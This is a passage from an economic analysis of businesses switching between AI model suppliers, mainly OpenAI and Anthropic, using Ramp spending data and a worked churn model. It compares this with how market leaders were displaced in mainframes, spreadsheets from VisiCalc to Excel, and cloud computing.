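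Technical leads don't explain the timing of the crossover well either. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on Epoch's index on 23 April 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp's revised figures. Meanwhile, Claude's users were complaining about outages, usage limits and worse results. Companies may have been acting on what they had learned about Claude over the winter, since they usually decide to buy some time after a trial.

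### Most customers added Claude before dropping GPT

In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their customers on Ramp per month. Ramp argued that OpenAI's rate would have been higher if companies had been leaving GPT for Claude in large numbers.

This is mostly right, though some customers could have switched even if both companies had the same churn rate. OpenAI had about twice as many customers as Anthropic, so at the same rate it lost about twice as many. Between December and January, it would have lost about 1.5% of all businesses on Ramp. Anthropic must have signed up about 3.5% of all businesses on Ramp to replace its own losses and grow as it did. Even if every business that left OpenAI went straight to Anthropic, they would make up only about two fifths of Anthropic's new customers.

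Most of Anthropic's customers (79%) were also paying OpenAI. Among all businesses, 16% paid both, twice the share a year earlier. A company may pay for both because its engineers prefer one model and its sales team another.

Ramp suggested that companies might be trying Anthropic as a second supplier and would later choose one of the two. If so, the share of businesses paying both should eventually fall. At first it rose, from about 41% of the businesses that paid either developer in January to about half in May. If the May share also applies to the April levels that Ramp first published, the businesses divide as follows.

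| Share of all businesses on Ramp | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both | 16% | 23% |
| Pay OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Pay Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

With the revised April levels, the share that paid only OpenAI would be about 13%, still a large fall in three months. Many of these businesses added Claude. Others probably dropped GPT, because the group that paid only Anthropic grew by 8 points while the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by less than 4. New companies replacing ones that had stopped buying AI could explain part of that gap, so the table can't show exactly how many switched completely. According to Ramp, 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

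Menlo's survey also found that only 11% of the companies had changed supplier over the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not changed model. Upgrades within a family were quick. Within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%.

The market was growing so fast that OpenAI's share could halve even though few companies left. Menlo estimates that spending on models through APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. OpenAI's customers were probably using its models more than before, even as it lost first place.

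Businesses have so far also mostly added cheaper models to the ones they already use. In June 2026, 5.8% of Ramp's business customers that buy AI used platforms that offer open and Chinese models alongside others. Of these, 96% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

### First-time buyers changed their minds

Companies buying AI for the first time could choose the model they thought best, because they had no old prompts to rewrite or contracts to finish. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard that uses Ramp's card data, tracks their choices from March 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI's share of these first-time buyers fell from 82% to 32%, while Anthropic's rose from 13% to 65%. Most of the change came late in that period, as OpenAI's share was still 77% shortly before September 2025.

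Anthropic's share among first-time buyers rose for companies of every size, from 16% to 53% among large companies and from 9% to 55% among small ones. This is evidence against the idea that large companies distrust Claude or can't use it. Large companies buying for the first time now choose it about as often as small ones do, so OpenAI's continued lead in the a16z survey is probably due partly to systems that large companies built earlier.

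First-time buyers may also have followed fashion, since a company that has used neither model has to rely on other people's opinions. Their choices therefore measure reputation well and quality slightly less well.

New AI buyers were too few to explain Anthropic's rise on their own. Between January and April 2026, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid for any AI rose by 3.8 percentage points, while the share that paid for Anthropic rose by 14.9. Even if every net new AI buyer had chosen Anthropic, that would explain only about a quarter of its gain. The rest had to come mainly from companies that already paid a rival.

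### A worked example of customers joining and leaving

The following example shows how a challenger can take first place without customers leaving the incumbent any faster. The starting numbers are invented, but the rates are close to those in Ramp's data.

The incumbent has 100 customers and the challenger has 50. Each loses 4% of its customers every month. Companies also make 10 new purchases a month, of which the challenger wins 6.5, the incumbent 3.2 and other suppliers 0.3. A purchase means that a company starts paying a supplier, whether or not it already pays another one.

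After one month the incumbent has 100 × 0.96 + 3.2 = 99.2 customers, and the challenger has 50 × 0.96 + 6.5 = 54.5. Repeating the calculation gives these totals:

| Months | Incumbent's customers | Challenger's customers | Original customers the incumbent still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 96 | 74 | 78 |
| 12 | 92 | 94 | 61 |
| 24 | 88 | 120 | 38 |

The challenger takes the lead after about 12 months, when the incumbent has 8% fewer customers than it started with. Both companies lose 4% of their customers a month, which gives each a customer half-life of 17 months.

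A formula gives the date directly. If G is the gap between the two suppliers' customers, next month's gap is 0.96 × G − 3.3, because the challenger wins 3.3 more purchases a month than the incumbent does. After n months the gap is

132.5 × 0.96ⁿ − 82.5

which reaches zero when n is 11.6.

With 5 new purchases a month, divided in the same proportions, the crossover takes 19 to 20 months. With 20 a month, it takes 6 to 7 months. Customers' opinion of the two suppliers is the same in all three cases, so the challenger overtakes faster only because more companies are buying.

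The lag is therefore a poor measure of loyalty. If the two suppliers instead win 5 purchases each but the incumbent loses 8% of its customers a month, the crossover comes after about 11 months, almost the same as in the first case. But the incumbent then has only 77 customers left. An investor who knew only the date of the crossover could not tell whether the incumbent's customers were content or leaving twice as fast as before.

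The example assumes that churn and new purchases stay constant. But a company that adds a second supplier might use both for a year and then cancel one to save money. Churn would then rise long after the challenger made the sale. Ramp's churn figures from January came too early to rule this out.

### After the crossover

Anthropic's growth slowed after it took the lead. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kitson (2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while Claude Fable's cost and data storage rules had put customers off. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days.

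The full figures for August were less favourable to OpenAI than the early ones. OpenAI gained 0.09 points that month and Anthropic gained 0.34, so the gap widened, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In September OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 0.2, but in October Anthropic regained all the ground it had lost. OpenAI's recovery was therefore real but small.

A better model doesn't always bring customers quickly. Anthropic was at or near the top of both indices from June onwards, yet it gained only about 2.4 points on Ramp between June and October, less than in May alone. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff because it did the work well enough. A new top model has little effect on these companies until its price falls.

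A third supplier, SpaceXAI, has also begun to grow. It sells Grok and appears in Ramp's September figures as xAI. Its share of businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Kharazian thinks it could follow Anthropic's path, with a programming product first and an agent for general users afterwards. Anthropic was at about the same level in January 2025 and took the lead some 16 months later. One month of fast growth is weak evidence that SpaceXAI will do the same, but it shows that companies are still willing to try another supplier.

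### A few companies supply most of the revenue

Ramp's adoption figures count a bakery with one Claude subscription and a software company with a thousand programmers as one customer each, though their bills are very different. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October the firms in the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee on AI, over 600 times the median firm's $16.32.

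A developer could therefore lose most of its income by losing one customer in 100, or lose dozens of small customers with little financial effect. Neither loss would be obvious from a monthly churn rate of 4%.

The large spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This may be why a model's programming ability has mattered more than its average score across many tests. It could also make revenue less stable than the number of customers, because similar companies are likely to notice a better coding model at about the same time.

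Spending shares can move quickly. Among businesses that track their token use through Ramp, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% in one week of late September to 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1% (Ramp (2026)). But Anthropic's share of tokens rose by only 3.7 points. Most of the shift in spending came from prices, as the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42% and Anthropic's by 16%. Weekly figures are also noisy. Kharazian found that over October as a whole, token spending grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which would have moved the shares slightly toward OpenAI.

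Large companies can usually make such a shift without cancelling anything, because 81% of those in the a16z survey were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

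## How long did leaders last in earlier markets for business computing?

A better spreadsheet program overtook the market leader in nine months, and the next one to do so took about five years. In mainframes and cloud computing, most customers stayed with their supplier. These markets resemble the AI market more than currencies do, because the buyers were mostly companies and public offices choosing tools for their own work.

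### Mainframes

In the 1970s large organisations ran their payrolls and records on mainframes, big central computers that were expensive to replace. Programs written for one maker's machines usually would not run on another's, so customers who switched makers had to convert them. IBM led the market. In trade surveys, about 90% of its private customers who bought a new system chose IBM again, while other makers kept 60% to 80% of theirs.

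With 90% loyalty, the half-life formula gives 6.6 purchases before IBM loses half its customers. If companies bought a mainframe every five years (an invented figure), that would take more than 30 years. This estimate is rough because the surveys counted only customers who bought something, but 30 years is a very long time in AI.

High loyalty could reflect either switching costs or satisfaction. Greenstein (1990) tried to separate the two using US federal agencies' purchases from 1972 to 1983, in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*. Federal offices were much less loyal to IBM than private companies. Federal sites that had only IBM systems bought just 56% of their new systems from IBM. Many people blamed politics, because Congressman Jack Brooks, who helped oversee federal computer buying, had a reputation for obstructing purchases from IBM.

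Greenstein found that much of the difference came from IBM's own products. Many agencies had bought its 1400 series in the early 1960s. IBM's later 360 and 370 families could imitate a 1400 only inefficiently, and government auditors advised offices to redesign their old programs instead. An office with a 1400 therefore faced converting its programs even if it stayed with IBM, while one with a 360 could move to a 370 and keep its software.

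The table shows how having a maker's system on site changed the odds that an office would choose the same maker again. The figures are calculated from Greenstein's main equation and leave out the smaller effects of a system's age and size.

| System already on site | Odds of choosing the same maker, compared with an office that had none of its systems |
|---|---|
| A system from one of IBM's rivals | 17 times as high |
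| IBM 360 or 370 | 7 times as high |
| Only older IBM systems | 0.6 times as high |

The estimates are imprecise, so the gap between 17 and 7 is uncertain, and Greenstein treats the two advantages as about equal. In the last row, an office with only an old, incompatible IBM machine was no more likely to buy from IBM than an office that had never owned an IBM system.

This is fairly good evidence that switching costs mattered, since the maker was the same in both cases and only the compatibility differed. It isn't conclusive, because federal overseers may have pushed hardest for a change of supplier at the offices with 1400s, since those offices could not argue that leaving IBM would cost them more than staying. Greenstein also found that once an office had one system from a maker, the amount it had invested with that maker made little difference. He suggests that the main costs may have been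 one-time costs, such as training staff and setting up the operating system.

Agencies complained in the late 1970s that the government's central purchasing office ignored conversion costs when it compared bids. Cabral and Greenstein (1989), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, point out that ignoring these costs can save the buyer money by forcing the incumbent to bid lower, but it risks an expensive move if the rival wins. Suppose a rival bids $1 million and conversion would cost $200,000. The incumbent can charge almost $1.2 million and still win if the buyer counts the conversion cost, but has to bid below $1 million if the buyer ignores it.

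The federal records show how slowly the mix of machines in use can change. In 1972 agencies acquired 114 systems from Univac and only 57 from IBM. IBM was still the largest supplier in 1983, although its share of installed systems had fallen to 28%, from about 40% in 1971. The records do not give a lag, because there is no agreed date when a rival's mainframes became better than IBM's.

### From VisiCalc to Lotus 1-2-3

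The dates are better documented for spreadsheet programs, because computer magazines reviewed them constantly. VisiCalc, the first one, cost $250. Lotus 1-2-3 went on sale in January 1983 at $495, and reviewers immediately preferred it. *Chapter 8 Major Markets*, by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, quotes a reviewer in Byte who called 1-2-3 "revolutionary instead of evolutionary". By October, PC World was reporting that 1-2-3 outsold VisiCalc.

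The lag was therefore about nine months, even though the new program cost twice as much. The IBM PC was new, and many buyers had probably never owned a spreadsheet, so they had no old files to convert. In that respect they were like companies buying AI for the first time.

### From Lotus 1-2-3 to Excel

Lotus led for almost a decade. Its customers had more to lose by leaving than VisiCalc's did, because many had written macros, small programs inside a spreadsheet that automate repetitive work. An office might have had hundreds of them, and staff who used them without knowing how they worked.

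Microsoft released Excel for the PC in late 1987. That November, PC Magazine wrote that Excel made 1-2-3 "look like a rough draft". Over the next ten years, 1-2-3 won only one of the comparison reviews that Liebowitz and Margolis collected. Excel passed it in PC World's reader rankings by 1992, a lag of about five years.

The end date is approximate. PC World asked readers to pick the leading spreadsheet, and their answers probably mixed popularity with quality. However, the February/March issue of the magazine Compute! (1992) still referred to 1-2-3's "continued market leadership", so Excel probably did not overtake it in sales much earlier. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, put Excel's average gain at 8 points of market share a year. If Excel started near zero, it would have had about 40% after five years, plausibly enough to overtake a declining leader.

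The start date is more doubtful. Excel ran only under Windows, which few people used before version 3.0 appeared in 1990. Most users had to start Windows to open a spreadsheet, then return to the older DOS system for their other programs. Excel also worked best with a mouse, which few PCs had. In September 1988 the magazine Personal Computing gave Excel 1.3 for speed, while its rivals averaged about 7, although Excel ranked first for practicality.

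A company with ordinary PCs in 1988 could reasonably have decided that 1-2-3 was still better for its purposes. The lag is only about two years if counted from Windows 3.0, when Excel became practical for many more offices. The dollar presents the same problem, because many traders could not easily use it until American banking law changed.

### Quality, Windows and office suites

By the early 1990s, Excel had better reviews than Lotus 1-2-3, suited Windows better, and came in a package with other office programs. Price was a smaller factor, since Lotus did not clearly undercut Microsoft until 1996.

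Borland's Quattro helps show how much quality alone mattered. It came out at about the same time as Excel but ran under DOS, so customers could use it on the computers they already had. It was compatible with 1-2-3, cheaper at first, and preferred by most reviewers. Yet it never overtook 1-2-3, which outsold it by about 7 to 1 in 1988 and 2 to 1 in 1995. The gap narrowed partly because customers left 1-2-3 for Excel.

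Liebowitz and Margolis explain that a customer who was going to the trouble of leaving Lotus might as well choose the best program, and that Microsoft could copy enough disks for everyone who wanted one. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why so many customers stayed with 1-2-3 in the late 1980s, when Excel was impractical for them and Quattro was available. Quattro was somewhat better, but apparently not by enough to make them switch.

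Windows seems to have mattered more. Lotus's decline in the reader rankings sped up after 1990. Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, studied spreadsheet prices from 1985 to 1992 and found that buyers paid extra for Lotus-style menus in the late 1980s, but paid even more for a graphical interface by the early 1990s. Lotus was slow to produce a Windows version, and its first one was essentially a translation of a DOS program.

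Lotus also made mistakes that had nothing to do with its customers' loyalty. It bet on OS/2, an operating system that failed, and put its most original ideas into Improv, a separate program for an expensive computer that few people bought. If Lotus had released a good Windows spreadsheet in 1990, it might have kept its lead much longer.

The effect of office suites is harder to separate from that of Windows, because the two spread at about the same time. A suite gave buyers three to five major programs for less than the price of two, according to Compute! (1994). A company that wanted Microsoft's word processor could therefore get Excel for little extra. But Lotus sold a suite too, and reviewers had favoured Excel for years before suites became common. Suites probably helped Excel displace Lotus's spreadsheet, but better reviews and Windows had already begun that shift.

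Owning Windows was not enough by itself for Microsoft to displace a leading program. Its personal finance program, Money, was cheaper than the market leader, Quicken, but Money's share of the Windows market hardly changed in the 1990s. Quicken itself had displaced an earlier leader within three years, after matching its quality at about a third of the price. The buyers were mostly individuals who had little need to exchange files, so this case is a weaker guide to how companies behave.

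In the same period, Microsoft Word replaced WordPerfect, the leading word processor under DOS, as offices moved to Windows. This shouldn't count as a second independent case, because the same companies were often replacing both programs for the same reasons, sometimes with a single purchase.

### What buyers paid for compatibility

Spreadsheet users exchanged files with colleagues and clients, so this market had a network effect that AI models mostly lack. Two studies estimated the size of this effect from prices.

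Gandal's *Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets* compared the list prices of spreadsheets sold between 1986 and 1991, using 91 observations. His preferred equation predicts the natural logarithm of a program's price from its features. The ability to use Lotus files adds 0.66 to that logarithm, which raises the predicted price of a program that would otherwise cost $100 to about $193.

Some of this premium may reflect other differences in quality. Programs that could read Lotus files also tended to have better graphics and larger worksheets. Gandal's equation adjusts for those features, but it can't adjust for every difference. He also had no sales figures and few discount prices. When he assumed that shops discounted the compatible programs much more heavily than the others, the premium fell but was still about 38%.

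*Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software* (Brynjolfsson and Kemerer, 1996) found that programs with Lotus-style menus sold at a 46% premium between 1987 and 1992. A program with 1% more existing users also had a price about 0.75% higher. Popular programs may have been better in ways the study did not measure, so network effects may explain only part of that difference.

Lotus could lose despite the large premium for compatibility because rivals could offer the Lotus format too. The share of programs in Gandal's data that were compatible with Lotus rose from 42% in 1986 to 88% in 1989. Compute! told its readers in 1992 that every current spreadsheet could read 1-2-3 files, so a company could leave Lotus and still open its old work.

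Macros were harder to move. Lotus sued companies that copied its program too closely, and forced Borland to remove a feature that ran Lotus macros without changes. This made switching harder than it needed to be. AI developers have so far done almost the opposite by accepting requests in each other's formats and sharing a standard for connecting tools.

### Cloud computing

Companies that use a cloud provider run their own software on its machines. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated this market and found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year (*Cloud Services Market Investigation*, final decision, 2025).

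If exactly 1% of cloud customers left every year, the half-life would be 69 years. That isn't a forecast, since the industry is only about twenty years old, but AI companies lose customers much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their customers on Ramp every month in early 2026. The two rates are measured differently, though, since a company that cancels a Claude subscription may not have moved to a rival.

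The CMA gives several reasons for the low rate:

- Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. These weigh most on smaller customers and on those that store a lot of data.
- The providers' services have different features and interfaces, so customers have to rebuild software that relies on them.
- Staff who know one provider's system often lack the skills for another.
- Splitting work between clouds can cause delays as data travels between them.

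Many customers think these costs outweigh the benefits of moving. But the CMA notes in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that customers who have never considered switching may not have an informed view of whether the fees are an obstacle. A survey of contented customers could therefore understate the cost of leaving.

Using a second cloud is more common than switching, particularly among large customers, but most of their spending usually stays with one provider. Rivals could profitably match discounts for committed spending, so the CMA did not find that these discounts were harming competition.

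Although so few customers switch providers, Microsoft has gained share in basic cloud infrastructure since 2020 and Amazon has lost it. In 2024 each had between 30% and 40%. British spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year over that period, so about two thirds of the spending in 2024 was growth since 2020. Microsoft could therefore catch up by winning new work while Amazon's customers stayed. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* found that providers compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time.

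In March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would act on egress fees and make it easier to use their clouds together. By October it believed they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). If switching stays below 1% after the fees fall, the work of rebuilding software is probably the main obstacle to switching.

The CMA also found in its decision that customers were "unable or unwilling" to leave several Microsoft products, including the office packages that contain Excel and Word. Excel has led for more than thirty years, and no later change has reopened the market as Windows did. This doesn't prove that customers are stuck with a worse product, since that would be true only if a rival were better.

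### Can a worse product keep its lead?

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether markets get stuck with inferior products. Paul David argued in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard that they can. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. A better layout could therefore fail even if everyone would have gained by switching together.

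W. Brian Arthur developed a more general theory, in which each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it and early choices can decide the outcome. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more for each earlier user, while B is worth 8 at first and 3 more for each earlier user. The first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 8. The second chooses A because 11 is more than 8, and every later buyer does the same. The twenty-first buyer gets 30 from A but would have got 68 from B if the first twenty had chosen it. The group ends up with the worse technology even though each buyer chose the one that was worth more to them at the time.

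Liebowitz and Margolis do not dispute that this is possible in theory, but they say they have investigated the supposed real examples, including the keyboard, and know of no genuine one. They apply a strict standard, however. In *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, they count a market as locked in only if customers fail to adopt a better product whose benefits exceed the total cost of switching, excluding the cost of coordinating with each other. If a company keeps 1-2-3 because rewriting its macros would cost more than it would gain from Excel, they regard its decision as efficient.

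This definition is reasonable for deciding whether a market has failed, but it matters much less for predicting how long a leader will last. Lotus's customers took about five years to move, whether or not they were right to wait. Liebowitz and Margolis also admit that a proper test for excessive delay would require knowing how fast customers should switch, which nobody does.

They offer two other tests of network effects. If these effects were strong, a challenger should gain share slowly at first and then faster once it becomes popular, but Excel's share rose fairly steadily. Software should also become more valuable, and therefore more expensive, as more people use it, yet the average price sellers received for a spreadsheet fell by more than 80% between 1988 and 1997.

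The first test is fair evidence against sudden tipping. It is weaker evidence against network effects in general, because rivals could read Lotus's files and customers could leave at different times. The second test is less convincing, because competition and office suites lowered prices across the market, and the pricing studies found that more popular and more compatible programs still sold for more than others in the same years.

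The evidence from spreadsheets therefore supports Liebowitz and Margolis on which product wins, and David and Arthur on part of the delay. But it comes from a market where the leader did fall, during a change of operating system that its rival controlled. A market without such a change would be a harder test of the claim that better products soon win. Quattro's failure to pass 1-2-3 under DOS is closer to what David and Arthur would expect.

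Liebowitz and Margolis have a simpler explanation for the five years. Software companies often overtake one another, so customers expect a good supplier to catch up in its next version. In their view, customers gave up on Lotus only after two generations of 1-2-3 had disappointed them. If customers' patience depends on the number of disappointing versions rather than the time that passes, it should run out much sooner in AI, where new versions arrive every few months.

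### What separates short lags from long ones

In the table, the spreadsheet dates come from magazines that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, the mainframe figures from Greenstein, and the cloud figures from the CMA.

| Leader and rival | Rival judged better | Rival passes leader | Lag | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3 | January 1983 | By October 1983 | 9 months | Byte review, PC World sales report |
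| Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel | November 1987 | 1992 | 5 years, or 2 from Windows 3.0 | PC Magazine review, PC World reader rankings |
| Lotus 1-2-3 and Quattro | 1988 | Not by 1995 | More than 7 years | Magazine reviews, unit sales |
| IBM and other mainframes, federal offices | No agreed date | Not by 1983, in machines installed | Unknown | Federal inventories |
| Amazon and Microsoft, cloud infrastructure | No agreed date | Roughly level in 2024 | Unknown | CMA share estimates |

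Customers seem slower to switch when the supplier stores their data. Cloud customers, who keep their data and running software on the supplier's machines, are the least likely to move, whereas spreadsheet users kept their files on their own disks. A company that sends text to an AI model and saves the answers itself is more like the spreadsheet user, but one whose supplier stores its agents' memory and work records is closer to the cloud customer.

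File compatibility allowed customers to switch spreadsheets but did not make them switch quickly. Quattro was fully compatible with 1-2-3 but never overtook it, while Excel did, even though one reviewer called it the least compatible of the major spreadsheets. Compatibility may matter most as a minimum requirement, because customers need to be able to open their old work but want a better reason than that to switch.

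That reason was often a change of platform, which meant customers had to redo their work whichever supplier they chose. Lotus gained when the IBM PC arrived and lost when Windows did. IBM lost its advantage at federal offices whose old machines had no compatible successor. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, and Lotus's poor decisions explain some of its decline. But the mainframe result is based on hundreds of purchases and fits the same pattern.

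When an AI developer retires a model, its customers face a smaller version of this choice. Most of the software projects Kim studied stayed with the same supplier, much as offices with a System/360 tended to stay with IBM.
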